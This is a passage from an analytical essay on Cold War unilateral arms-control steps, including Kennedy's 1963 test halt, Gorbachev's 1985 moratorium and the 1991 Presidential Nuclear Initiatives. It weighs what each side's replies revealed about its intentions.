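A year after Osgood's book came out, President John F. Kennedy took steps that looked much like the opening move it proposed. In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, he asked Americans to re-examine their attitude towards the Soviet Union and announced that talks on a nuclear test ban would soon begin in Moscow. He also said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". Eight weeks later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a test ban treaty.

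Kennedy said in his *American University Commencement* (1963) that the halt was meant to "make clear our good faith and solemn convictions". This makes it a signal of American intentions, which is how Osgood saw initiatives. Nothing suggests that Kennedy designed it to learn the intentions of the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev. But Khrushchev responded, and his response seems at first to show that he wanted restraint too.

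### From the speech to the 1964 cutbacks

The Soviets first responded as country B did in the earlier example. Moscow turned off the transmitters that jammed the Voice of America so that Soviet citizens could hear the speech, and *Pravda* and *Izvestia* printed it in full, according to Bunn (2023) in *Biden Must Heed JFK’s Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*. The Clinton St. Quarterly reports that on 15 June Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production. Within ten days of the speech, the two governments agreed to install a crisis hotline, though Kennedy had said in the speech that it had already been proposed.

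On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev offered to ban nuclear tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where nobody needed inspectors. The two sides had argued for years about how often foreign inspectors could visit Soviet territory to check whether a tremor was an earthquake or an underground test. The United States wanted eight to ten visits a year, and the Soviet Union would allow two or three. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, and the negotiators initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty ten days later. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it on 5 August, the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it took effect on 10 October.

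By the end of the year the two sides had also outlined an agreement to keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Bunn adds that both announced lower military spending, small troop withdrawals from the front lines in Central Europe, and cuts in the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in warheads. The fissile cuts came in 1964, after Kennedy's death. The governments consulted informally before each announcement but did not negotiate the details or verify the results. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example".

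| Date | Step | Cost to the side taking it | How the other side could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June 1963 | Washington promises no atmospheric tests while others refrain | None before summer 1964 | Sensors that detect explosions in the air |
| June 1963 | Moscow stops jamming and prints the speech | Small: Soviet citizens heard an American president argue for peace | By radio and newspaper |
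| 15 June 1963 | Khrushchev orders a halt to bomber production | Depends on how many more bombers he wanted | Slowly, as new aircraft failed to appear |
| By 20 June 1963 | Both agree to a hotline | Equipment and staff | Each side runs one end |
| 5 August 1963 | Both sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty | All tests except those underground | Each side's own sensors, without inspectors |
| Late 1963 | Both prepare a ban on weapons in orbit | Almost nothing | Tracking of satellites, though not of what they carry |
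| After the treaty | Both announce smaller budgets and troop withdrawals | Modest | Troop movements are visible, but published budgets can mislead |
| 1964 | Both announce cutbacks in fissile material | Depends on how much more each side needed | No agreed verification |

Most of the steps in the table either required little sacrifice from an exploitative rival or were hard for the other side to check. The orbital ban required the least, since neither government planned to put such weapons in space. The fissile cutbacks might have involved a real sacrifice, but neither side could confirm the other had made it. The treaty was the only step that might have been both a real sacrifice and easy to check.

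The treaty's clearest benefit was to public health. The two superpowers and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere, although France and China did not. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, cite a 2001 US government study that tentatively concluded that fallout from 1950s tests may have killed more than 11,000 Americans.

### Did the United States have tests to give up?

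Kennedy's halt to atmospheric nuclear tests did not constrain the United States for about a year, because it was not yet ready to test. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, an internal account written by an American official in 1963, Kennedy announced the halt partly because Washington expected the Soviets to start a new atmospheric series soon, while the United States "would not be ready until the summer of 1964".

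Planning for atmospheric tests also went on as before. In his *Office Diary* (1963), Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, records a meeting on 21 June, eleven days after the speech, to discuss "the proposed shots for the 1964 atmospheric test series". The halt could therefore have prevented tests that the United States was actually planning, and the treaty later ruled them out. But the promise in June was conditional, and if the Soviets had tested first, the United States could have held its 1964 series more or less on schedule.

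Officials disagreed about the value of atmospheric tests. During the earlier argument over whether to resume them, Wiesner told the White House in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)* that he saw no critical need to do so. He quoted a panel of scientists who thought that testing only underground would make some experiments harder and more expensive without seriously limiting weapons development. In July 1962 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara pointed out that a ban confined to the atmosphere would let the United States keep testing underground without having to worry about Soviet cheating. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed, insisting in April 1963 that only energetic testing "in all environments" could keep the United States ahead.

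The halt was therefore weak as a costly signal. An American government that only wanted to embarrass Moscow could have made the same promise, waited for the Soviet tests it expected, and let Khrushchev take the blame. The speech announcing the halt was more of a political sacrifice. Many Americans regarded any bargain with Moscow as appeasement, and Thomas Dodd, a senator from Kennedy's own party, had said in March that test-ban concessions would "court war". *John F. Kennedy at American University* (Bostdorff and Ferris, 2014) describes how Kennedy wrote the speech with his aide Ted Sorensen and a few advisers sworn to secrecy, because he feared that the State and Defense Departments would fill it with the usual threats. Kennedy would have found it awkward to reverse himself a month after such a public speech, and Khrushchev presumably knew that.

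The halt's timing made it a poor signal but a better probe of Soviet intentions, because Washington lost nothing by waiting, while Moscow could test for a year without an American series in reply. If the Soviets had a test series planned, an exploitative leadership had some reason to go ahead with it.

For a few days Kennedy thought the Soviets had tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. On 21 June he told the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that American intelligence had evidence of a second suspicious event near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. In *Message from President Kennedy to Macmillan, June 21* (1963), he wrote of an "increasingly high probability" that Khrushchev had ordered small atmospheric tests. He was considering whether to quietly accept such tests as a rough equivalent of American underground tests, or to offer to pause the underground tests for a while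 if Khrushchev postponed his.

Bunn writes that the Soviets did pause their testing, though they never formally announced it. If so, Kennedy nearly mistook a cooperative response for a betrayal in the area where the United States could best observe its rival. American acoustic sensors had picked up the first big Soviet explosion of September 1961 almost immediately, although very small explosions were harder to identify.

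### Etzioni's "Kennedy experiment"

The episode takes its usual name from "The Kennedy Experiment", an article by the sociologist Amitai Etzioni. In his account, the Soviet Union responded to a series of American initiatives with steps of its own, and the resulting thaw was out of proportion to the military value of anything either side gave up. The Clinton St. Quarterly, which quotes him at length, agrees that many of the gestures mattered more psychologically than strategically and that neither government closed off any later option.

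Etzioni thought events had disproved critics' warnings that Moscow would take advantage of American restraint. In his view, Washington faced an unforeseen difficulty because the Soviets reciprocated and also offered initiatives of their own. Washington had to respond to these or spoil the new mood, which meant it "could lose control of the experiment."

On 15 July Khrushchev suggested freezing military budgets at their 1963 level and agreeing on the size of the forces in the two Germanies, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks. He also wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. American officials disliked the pact because it would have implied that the West accepted the division of Germany, and the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, was already bitter that nobody had consulted him about the test ban.

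Etzioni gave several reasons why the process stalled that autumn. The administration felt that public hopes for further measures were too high. The allies, especially West Germany, were increasingly objecting. With an election a year away, the administration also did not seem to want any more accommodations.

If he was right, Washington, the first mover, stopped before Moscow did. Osgood's rules cover in detail what to do when the other side fails to reply, but they barely address a rival whose replies go further than the first mover's allies or voters will follow. Under his third rule, Washington should have answered a genuine response with a larger step, but it hesitated. That hesitation also cut the test short, since larger steps would have put more at stake and might have revealed more about Moscow's intentions.

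Khrushchev's extra offers, which included a non-aggression pact, were weak evidence of good intentions. A rival that gives more than it must usually reveals something about its intentions, but Khrushchev had his own reasons to want the pact. Whatever his wider aims were, it would have strengthened the Soviet position in Germany and set NATO's members quarrelling.

The stall may also have been less complete than Etzioni thought. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), also by Bunn, points out that Etzioni missed the steps that continued under Lyndon Johnson. The cutbacks in fissile material production came in 1964, the election year, so electoral caution cannot have ruled out every step. Perhaps the steps that survived were those that needed neither an ally's consent nor a Senate vote.

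### Was Kennedy following Osgood?

Bunn states in the 2013 article that Kennedy was familiar with *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, and in 2023 he wrote that the initiative drew on Osgood's ideas. He does not say how he knows. But the Clinton St. Quarterly reported in 1987 that McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, had only recently heard of GRIT and said Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech.

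Accounts of the drafting say that Sorensen and Kennedy used other sources, including a memorandum by Charles E. Johnson of the National Security Council staff on what "peace" could mean in the late twentieth century. They also had a draft from Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review* and a campaigner against nuclear weapons. Osgood's book may still have had some influence, since someone else in the White House could have read it even if Bundy missed it. Finding a copy there would prove only that someone had the chance to read it, not that it influenced the speech.

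The speech does not follow Osgood's rules very closely either. Kennedy stated his peaceful intent plainly and presented the halt as part of a broader policy, as Osgood advised. But he did not announce the step in advance or explicitly invite a reply in whatever form Moscow preferred, and by Bundy's account he had no series of further steps ready. The halt was also conditional from the start, whereas Osgood wanted the first mover to continue for a considerable period whatever the rival did. Kennedy could also have got the idea of a unilateral test halt without Osgood, because Moscow had announced one in March 1958.

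Proof that Kennedy had worked from the book would show where he got the idea, but not whether the speech changed Khrushchev's behaviour. The dates give some reason to doubt that it did.

### What moved Khrushchev?

Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev agreed to hold the Moscow talks before Kennedy's speech, not in response to it. Kennedy and Macmillan had written jointly to Khrushchev about a test ban on 15 April. On 30 April Khrushchev agreed to receive a personal representative of the president and suggested 10 to 12 June for the visit, according to the notes to *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* (1963). Kennedy spoke at American University on 10 June and told his audience that the three leaders had already agreed to hold talks.

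Khrushchev's acceptance of a limited ban looks more promising, because it was a real change of position. He had turned down such a ban when Washington and London offered it in August 1962, and Burr and Montford say he kept rejecting it out of hand until the late spring of 1963. But according to Bostdorff and Ferris, evidence that emerged years later shows that he had decided to accept before Kennedy spoke and had not yet told anyone in Washington. His main opponent in the Soviet leadership, Frol Kozlov, had suffered a stroke in April, which gave Khrushchev more freedom to act.

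If that is correct, the speech did not produce the decision, though it may well have made the decision easier for Khrushchev to defend. He still faced generals and Eastern European governments who thought he had been humiliated over Cuba, and he could now point to an American president who spoke of the Soviet Union with respect. Another State Department *Editorial Note* records that on 26 July he told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that the speech was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt. The negotiators had initialled the treaty the day before, so he had every reason to be gracious.

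Cousins's role suggests that Kennedy was not really the first mover. In American University's *Norman Cousins* (2023), the historian Peter Kuznick describes a letter that Khrushchev sent Kennedy after the missile crisis, proposing to remove everything in their relations that could cause another. The proposal included a non-aggression treaty and an end to all nuclear tests. Kennedy's answer was lukewarm. In December 1962, Cousins went to Moscow at Kennedy's request to persuade Khrushchev that the president also wanted better relations. He went again in April and reported that Khrushchev was frustrated. When Kennedy asked what would reassure Khrushchev, Cousins recommended a speech, and on 1 June he submitted a sixteen-page draft.

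Khrushchev also believed that he had already made a concession and that the Americans had rejected it. In December 1962 he wrote to accept two or three inspections a year, believing that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered two to four. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. From the Soviet point of view, Kennedy's June speech was a late reply to a Soviet initiative.

That makes the episode a weaker test of Soviet intentions, because Kennedy had learned privately what Khrushchev wanted to hear and then said it. The Soviets also had some warning of the speech through informal consultations. By then a warm public response was almost certain, so Kennedy could learn little from it that Cousins had not already told him. Cousins, as a trusted go-between, deserves at least as much credit as the public gestures for the small amount of trust the two governments developed.

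The missile crisis of October 1962 is often given as the underlying cause of the breakthrough, and it must have mattered, since both leaders wrote about arms control in the messages that ended the crisis. But fear of nuclear war doesn't explain why the breakthrough took until the following summer. Talks in New York in January 1963 broke down over the number of inspections, and in March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would add "not a single one".

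The quarrel with China fits the timing better. Soviet and Chinese leaders were holding bitter talks in July, while Harriman was in Moscow. On 18 July Harriman reported that this battle was Khrushchev's "first preoccupation", and that he meant to use the treaty to isolate China as the one country refusing to cooperate. The wife of the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, similarly said at an embassy reception that the treaty would be a way to call Beijing to account when it tested its first bomb. The CIA's list of Soviet motives also included easing tension in Europe, so that Moscow could cut defence spending, and slowing the spread of nuclear weapons. Moscow was especially worried about a West German bomb.

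These explanations are compatible. The crisis probably made both leaders willing, the private messages kept them talking, and China gave Khrushchev a reason to settle that summer on terms he had refused a year before. So the speech played a supporting role, perhaps an important one.

### Would an exploitative Soviet Union have answered differently?

An exploitative Soviet leadership would have had good reasons to sign the treaty. It would have gained a political weapon against China and an obstacle to a West German bomb, while keeping foreign inspectors out. It could also have hoped for what the Joint Chiefs feared, a "euphoria in the world" that would make the West less vigilant. The smaller steps would have been even easier for it to accept. A government planning to get ahead of the United States would still want a hotline to help avoid an accidental war. Both types of rival were likely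 to reply as Moscow did, so by Bayes' rule the reply should have changed American beliefs only slightly.

The Soviets probably revealed the most about their intentions by refraining from testing. Kennedy's halt left them a year in which they could have run an atmospheric series unopposed, and they had ended the earlier moratorium in 1961 with a very large series. But Moscow may have had less left to learn, because the two superpowers had set off more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, including a 50-megaton Soviet bomb. A new series would also have wrecked a treaty that Moscow wanted for other reasons.

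The treaty might have been a real sacrifice for the Soviets if they were behind in the arms race. McNamara told Adenauer that it would leave the United States with nuclear technology "which the Soviets will never be able to obtain". A rival determined to overtake the United States should have been reluctant to accept that. But the Joint Chiefs thought Moscow was ahead in very powerful weapons, in which case the treaty also protected a Soviet lead. How much Khrushchev gave up depends on what he believed about the nuclear balance, which even American officials disagreed about.

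Khrushchev's refusal of inspections is no easier to interpret. On 15 July he withdrew even the two or three he had offered, which an American sceptic could take as a sign that he planned to cheat. But he wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", and a frightened state has as much reason as an ambitious one to keep foreigners away from its weapons. He was also right that Washington hoped to learn about more than nuclear tests. Eisenhower had wanted inspection partly to get "qualified observers" into a closed society.

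Underground testing is the most important evidence for judging whether either side wanted restraint. Scoville (1977), in *The Politics of Achieving Meaningful Arms Control*, complained that both countries simply moved their tests underground and tested at a higher rate than before. At best, in his view, the treaty protected the environment. But he did not think this counted against unilateral steps. He cited Kennedy's halt as a success because it led to a treaty within two months, and he blamed the extent of American underground testing on the bargain Kennedy struck at home to win support for the treaty.

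That bargain was expensive. The Joint Chiefs agreed to support the treaty only if the United States tested aggressively underground, kept its weapons laboratories strong, improved its monitoring and stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests. The last condition alone cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion by the time Congress ended it in 1993. Preparations for more powerful underground tests began in August 1963, the month the treaty was signed.

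Moscow may have expected the United States to hold back on underground tests. According to the August memorandum, American officials, including the diplomat Llewellyn Thompson, had discussed a tacit understanding that the United States would not go ahead with such tests unless it decided that the Soviets had overdone theirs. The memorandum refers to one record that Thompson had already told the Soviets this, and another that he could tell them. If he had, it concludes, they must have regarded the conditions the Joint Chiefs attached as "a low blow". Later Soviet underground tests are therefore poor evidence of exploitation, because a security-seeking government would also have tested if it felt misled or saw the Americans working on underground tests.

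Kennedy's second idea of 21 June, a temporary mutual pause in underground testing, would have constrained an exploitative rival much more than the treaty did. Scoville argued in 1977 that the treaty should at least have frozen such tests at existing or low levels. Kennedy hesitated because the pause resembled "the old unpoliced moratorium", which the Soviets had broken in 1961 and few in Washington were willing to defend. The pause would also have been hard to verify, because American instruments could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake.

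## Why did Moscow's 1985 test halt go unanswered when Washington's 1991 cuts drew a reply?

In 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, who had become Soviet leader in March, tried the pause in underground testing that Kennedy had considered in June 1963. He stopped all Soviet nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and promised not to resume before 1 January 1986, or for longer if the United States also stopped. The United States kept testing. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced large unilateral cuts in American nuclear forces, and Gorbachev responded eight days later with cuts of his own.

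Gorbachev wanted to get arms talks moving, and Bush mainly wanted Soviet warheads under safer control. Neither was testing the other's intentions, but a government running such a test would have had to interpret the same American silence in 1985 and the same Soviet reply in 1991. Bidgood and Revill's *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (2026), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, compares the two cases using documents from both sides.

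### Nineteen months without a Soviet test

Gorbachev first proposed a joint halt in a letter to President Ronald Reagan dated 10 June 1985. Secretary of State Shultz wrote in his covering note, *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan*, that at first glance the letter contained nothing "particularly new". On 28 July Gorbachev wrote again to say that the Soviet Union would stop testing alone, and the next day he announced it through the news agency TASS and on television.

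Gorbachev extended the halt in January 1986, as part of a plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000, and again in May 1986, August 1986 and January 1987. It lasted about 19 months, until the United States tested in February 1987. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during that time.

Gorbachev persisted, as Osgood recommended, but he specified the reply he wanted, which Osgood had advised against. The political scientist Alexander George thought the halt too conditional to count as GRIT, as Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff report in *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*.

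### Why Washington refused

Washington refused partly because it distrusted Moscow. Jack Matlock, a Soviet specialist on the White House staff, later explained that when Moscow expected no agreement, it typically told the public and the other government at the same time. Reagan's officials called the announcement a "grandstand call". They also remembered how Khrushchev had ended the earlier moratorium in 1961. Some believed that the Soviets had run unusually many tests just before stopping, and Reagan told reporters that they had "finished their tests; they don't have any more to do". If so, Moscow gave up as little in the first five months of the halt as Washington had with Kennedy's promise of 1963.

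The United States also had reasons not to reciprocate that had little to do with trust. Since 1981 it had been building a new generation of nuclear forces, including the B-1 bomber and the MX missile, while Soviet modernisation had slowed. A joint halt would have interrupted the American programme midway, when the Soviets had nearly finished theirs. Reagan said the United States would join a permanent ban only once it had matched Moscow militarily, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet*.

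Reagan also refused to trade away the Strategic Defense Initiative, his programme to develop defences against ballistic missiles. Some of his officials suspected the halt was aimed at it, and they were at least partly right. A Soviet paper prepared for the 1986 Reykjavik summit noted that limits on testing could hold back American work on directed-energy weapons and space-based systems. The halt could still have been sincere, since a government can want both to improve relations and to weaken a rival's programme.

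In December 1985 Reagan concluded that the United States would have to keep testing for as long as it and its allies depended on nuclear weapons for their security. On that reasoning, the United States would not have joined the halt even if American inspectors had been stationed at the Soviet test site and no one had doubted Gorbachev's good faith.

### The invitation to Nevada

Reagan did make a counteroffer, inviting Soviet experts to observe and measure an American test in Nevada. He had proposed mutual visits to test sites in a 1984 speech at the United Nations, and *Draft Presidential Letter to Gorbachev* (Matlock, 1985) shows that the State Department had orders to prepare the invitation by 18 July, ten days before Gorbachev's letter. When the letter came, officials hurried the invitation out to present it as "a counter to the Soviet ploy". The White House press office made it public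 just before Gorbachev's announcement. TASS dismissed it as an attempt to distract attention from American reluctance to limit testing.

Each government saw the other's offer as a publicity stunt, partly because of its timing. Under Osgood's rules, Moscow could have counted Washington's invitation as reciprocation. Accepting it would have required little of Moscow and could have shown whether Washington was serious about verification.

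American officials were less dismissive in private than in public. In a memorandum for Reagan, *Reply to Gorbachev's Letter of July 28, 1985*, national security adviser McFarlane noted that the administration had publicly rejected the proposal but that Reagan had not formally answered the letter. McFarlane's staff raised the possibility of offering private consultations on testing.

American and Soviet experts met six times in Geneva between July 1986 and July 1987 to discuss nuclear testing, and in September 1987 their governments agreed to begin full negotiations. In January 1988 each side visited the other's test site, and later that year they measured nuclear tests together in the Joint Verification Experiment. That work helped the two countries ratify, in 1990, two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground explosions. Bidgood and Revill think the halt helped revive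 the subject, but the visits Reagan had wanted took place only after the halt ended.

### Did persistence wear down distrust?

Alan Collins argues in *GRIT, Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War* (1998) that the halt had a larger effect. In a passage that Bidgood and Revill quote, he writes that Moscow's willingness to continue it despite American resistance "did begin to dismantle Western suspicion". The political scientists Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman similarly found that the halt improved the Soviet image among the American public, the allies and a few officials in Washington.

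Persistence might work because each extension of the halt held up more of Moscow's weapons work than the last and was harder to dismiss as a trick. A government that has just finished a series of tests loses little by pausing for five months, but by the second year its weapons designers have new work waiting.

But people in Washington could accept that the concessions were real and still draw the wrong lesson from them. In *Reply*, an answer to a critic, Collins (1999) says the Reagan administration seemed intent on "pocketing the concessions" and believed its own toughness had produced them. An official who believed this would respond to more Soviet restraint with more pressure. Osgood had hoped that a clear announcement and an intact deterrent would prevent this reading, but in Gorbachev's case they did not, at least at first.

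*Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War* (Ralph 1999) accepts that GRIT played a part in ending the military confrontation but argues that Collins neglected ideology. Jason Ralph holds that the Cold War ended only when the two sides came to share a liberal identity, and that American liberalism shaped how Washington reciprocated. He also suggests that Washington might have doubted whether Gorbachev could carry out his plans, even if it believed in his aims. A refusal for that reason would not show what Washington wanted. Collins replied that nobody had shown how influential such doubters were, and that he had never meant to explain the Cold War's end completely.

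Schneider and colleagues tested rival explanations for the improvement in relations statistically, using a record of public events between the two countries from 1948 to 1989. They found that Gorbachev's accession was largely responsible. It also made unilateral initiatives possible, but hostile behaviour offset their effect. American pressure in the early 1980s seems to have mattered less. However, they mainly asked why Soviet behaviour became more cooperative, while Collins's claim was about Western distrust. They also admit that the effect of a new leader is hard to separate from the effect of his policies.

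Gorbachev's later troop cuts are better evidence for Collins than the test halt. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would reduce Soviet forces by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without waiting for the talks on conventional forces. An exploitative Soviet Union would have wanted to keep those tanks. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff said that, if the cuts happened, the threat of a surprise conventional attack on Western Europe would effectively disappear. As Bunn and Holloway (1998) describe in *Arms Control without Treaties?*, NATO then agreed to discuss limits on combat aircraft and helicopters, which it had previously refused to do, and gave up a new short-range nuclear missile planned for Germany. They judge that the troop cuts had more important long-term results than any other unilateral step in their survey.

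Even so, Bunn and Holloway find that most of the unilateral measures that drew a response were conditional offers, in which one side would act if the other did something specific in return. Leaders could defend such offers more easily at home. Gorbachev could not defend his measures this way, and Soviet conservatives complained that he had given away too much for too little. Many of them supported the attempted coup against him in August 1991.

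### The cuts of 1991

The plotters held Gorbachev in Crimea for three days, and officials in Washington worried about who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. They worried most about tactical weapons, such as artillery shells and short-range missiles, which were scattered across republics that might soon become independent. On 27 September Bush announced steps that the United States would take whether or not Moscow reciprocated, and listed others that he hoped Moscow would take. The American steps and the Soviet response became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

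| | Bush, 27 September | Gorbachev, 5 October |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range weapons on land | Eliminate all ground-launched weapons | Eliminate artillery shells, mines and warheads for tactical missiles; store air-defence warheads and eliminate some |
| Tactical weapons at sea | Remove them from surface ships and attack submarines | Do the same, and propose that both sides eliminate them |
| Bombers | Take them off alert | Take them off alert and store their weapons |
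| Long-range land-based missiles | Take those due for elimination off alert | Take 503 off alert |
| New weapons | Cancel two mobile missile programmes and a new short-range missile for bombers | Cancel a small mobile missile and a short-range missile for bombers |
| Command | Put strategic forces under one command | Do the same |

Bush said the United States would dismantle more than 3,000 warheads and put over 1,000 more into storage. Observers expected the Soviet measures to cover more than 10,000. Gorbachev also promised to retire three more missile submarines, stop nuclear testing for a year, and go below the limits in START, the treaty on long-range weapons that he and Bush had signed in July. Bush announced a second round on 28 January 1992, and Boris Yeltsin, by then leading an independent Russia, followed the next day.

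### Why the reply came so easily

Both governments were short of money. The American deficit had reached about $200 billion, and Bush had asked his advisers whether any military cuts would save money while signalling that the world had changed. A Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles.

Both countries had also largely finished modernising their nuclear forces, and some of the weapons Bush gave up had few defenders. The US Navy was already interested in removing nuclear missiles from its surface ships, and Bush's national security adviser called one of the cancelled missiles "a terrible program". The Soviet Union had begun withdrawing tactical weapons from the outlying republics before Bush spoke. Bidgood and Revill found no clear evidence that worries about control of the arsenal shaped Gorbachev's reply, but he had ample reason to want those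 weapons back in Russia.

Many senior Soviet officials still doubted in 1991 that the American offer was genuine and had to be persuaded, according to Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev. The defence minister, a former air force officer, blocked a proposal to scrap the Soviet Union's nuclear bombers. In *Finishing START and Achieving Unilateral Reductions*, Baglione (1997) argues that neither the collapse of Soviet power nor domestic politics alone can explain the cuts.

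The way Bush delivered the news probably mattered less than it first seems. An American diplomat briefed Gorbachev on the morning of 27 September, Bush telephoned him later that day, and the televised speech followed that evening. Reagan had received about a day's notice in 1985, so if anything Gorbachev got less. But Bush also spoke to Gorbachev himself, and the two had known each other since 1985 and had just worked together against Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Bidgood and Revill say they cannot tell whether the personal approach, the good relationship or the size of the cuts made the difference, and nobody could from two cases that differ in so many ways.

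Gorbachev's test halts of 1985 and 1991 make a better comparison because the two steps were nearly the same. The second halt, which he began in October 1991 and Yeltsin extended, prompted members of both parties in Congress to introduce a bill suspending American tests. Bush signed it into law in October 1992, and the United States has not tested since. Between the two halts, the Cold War had ended and the American build-up had largely finished. Those changes could explain the better response even if Moscow was no more sincere the second time.

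The Soviet reply in 1991 also revealed less about Soviet aims than its size suggests. Even a government that meant to exploit American restraint would have had good reasons to bring its scattered warheads home if it had no money and its country was breaking apart. Gorbachev did go beyond what Bush had asked in some areas, which is some evidence of good faith. But within three months the Soviet Union no longer existed, so American officials had to judge a new government in Moscow.

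They also had no agreed way to check what either government did with its tactical weapons. Satellites can show a ship or a missile base but cannot count the artillery shells in a bunker. Bunn and Holloway wrote in 1998 that the two countries were reportedly dismantling 1,500 to 2,000 warheads a year, and that talks had not produced a comprehensive agreement on verifying the numbers. American officials have since accused Russia of failing to keep all its promises. The promises were never legally binding, and without inspections outsiders cannot confirm or refute the charge. The 1985 test halt was much easier to monitor, but it got no reply.

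### The Western retreat of 1955

Distrust played an even smaller part in an earlier failure. On 10 May 1955 the Soviet Union proposed a disarmament plan that accepted much of what Western governments had asked for, including their limits on the size of armies. The two sides were then close to agreement on the main terms of a treaty. But the United States did not accept the offer, and in September it suspended its support for its own earlier proposals.

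Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, concludes from declassified documents that Washington did not want an agreement. He calls the situation Deadlock, a game in which a player prefers both sides arming to both holding back. On the same 1-to-4 scale as before, such a player gets 4 from arming alone, 3 if both arm, 2 if both hold back and 1 from holding back alone. Arming is better by 2 whatever the other side does, so more reassurance cannot help. Evangelista therefore doubts explanations like Osgood's that focus on what leaders think of each other, and looks instead at the domestic coalitions that want weapons.

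A government can be in Deadlock without planning to exploit anyone. It may depend on the weapon for its defence, as Reagan said in December 1985 that the United States did. It may also be in Deadlock over one weapon but eager to limit another. Reagan refused to stop testing throughout Gorbachev's halt, yet in December 1987 he signed a treaty eliminating a class of missiles.

Khrushchev also cut the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men between 1953 and 1961. The Eisenhower administration dismissed the cuts as propaganda that economic conditions had forced on him. Economic pressure was probably a major reason for them. Such pressure also made it easier for Gorbachev to answer Bush in 1991, but a step that saves a government money is a weak signal of good faith.

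### Reading a silence

A Soviet analyst in August 1985 might have thought Washington equally likely to be security-seeking or exploitative. Because he knew about the MX missile and the Strategic Defense Initiative, he might have given a security-seeking Washington only a one in ten chance of joining the halt, and an exploitative one no chance. Reagan's refusal would then have lowered his confidence that Washington was security-seeking from 50 to about 47 percent.

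The extensions should not have changed Gorbachev's mind much either, because the same president was refusing for largely the same reasons each time. Nineteen months of silence were little more evidence than the first week. If Gorbachev treated all five refusals as independent, his confidence would fall too far, to 37 percent.

Gorbachev could have learned more by looking beyond the White House, because Congress responded cooperatively to another Soviet test halt. He had also continued a halt on testing anti-satellite weapons, and the Reagan administration responded in 1985 by testing one. But in 1986 Congress cut off money for further American tests against objects in space, as long as the Soviets held off testing too. That restriction lasted in one form or another until 1995.

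Bidgood and Revill suggest taking unilateral steps when both sides are at a similar stage of modernisation, because the rival can then reply more easily. They also advise telling the rival privately first, so that it does not dismiss the step as propaganda. Both measures should make a security-seeking rival more likely to reciprocate, but a reply that is easy to make is also easy for an exploitative rival. Suppose that in 1991 a security-seeking Moscow had a 95 percent chance of answering Bush's cuts and an exploitative one had an 80 percent chance. If Washington had considered the two types equally likely beforehand, a reply would have raised its confidence that Moscow was security-seeking only to 54 percent, while silence would have lowered it to 20 percent.

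## When has a rival's cooperation concealed preparations to break out?

Reagan's officials dismissed Gorbachev's nuclear test halt in 1985 with an earlier one in mind. Khrushchev had ended the moratorium of 1958 to 1961 with a long series of explosions, and they were determined "never to be taken in again", as Matlock recalls in a passage that Bidgood and Revill quote. In a worse case, the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in the 1970s and then secretly ran the world's largest programme for making them. Both times, the United States saw cooperation while Moscow was preparing to break out, that is, to gain a lead from the activity it had said it would give up.

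### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States and Britain stopped testing at the end of October 1958, when talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva. The Soviet Union stopped after two more explosions in early November. No treaty bound them. At the end of 1959, President Dwight Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume but would give notice first, while Moscow promised not to test unless a Western power did. France, which had never joined the halt, exploded its first bomb in February 1960, giving Moscow an excuse to resume. From then on the moratorium consisted of separate promises with different terms, and neither side had inspectors on the other's territory. Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023) traces the Soviet objection to inspectors partly to a fear that they would find out how far Moscow had exaggerated its nuclear strength.

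On 31 August 1961 Moscow announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb the next day. According to the State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), an estimate American intelligence analysts wrote a week later, the Soviet leaders had probably decided to do so in late July. Crews had been preparing the test sites for many months in case the leaders chose to resume.

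The analysts thought Soviet weapons designers had a growing list of things to test, most urgently missile defences. In the spring Moscow had apparently expected the United States to resume testing first and take the blame. By August the United States had not done so, and the West was standing firm over Berlin, where Khrushchev wanted concessions and a test series would frighten people. Moscow seems to have chosen the date because a conference of non-aligned states was about to open in Belgrade and would probably have condemned any return to testing.

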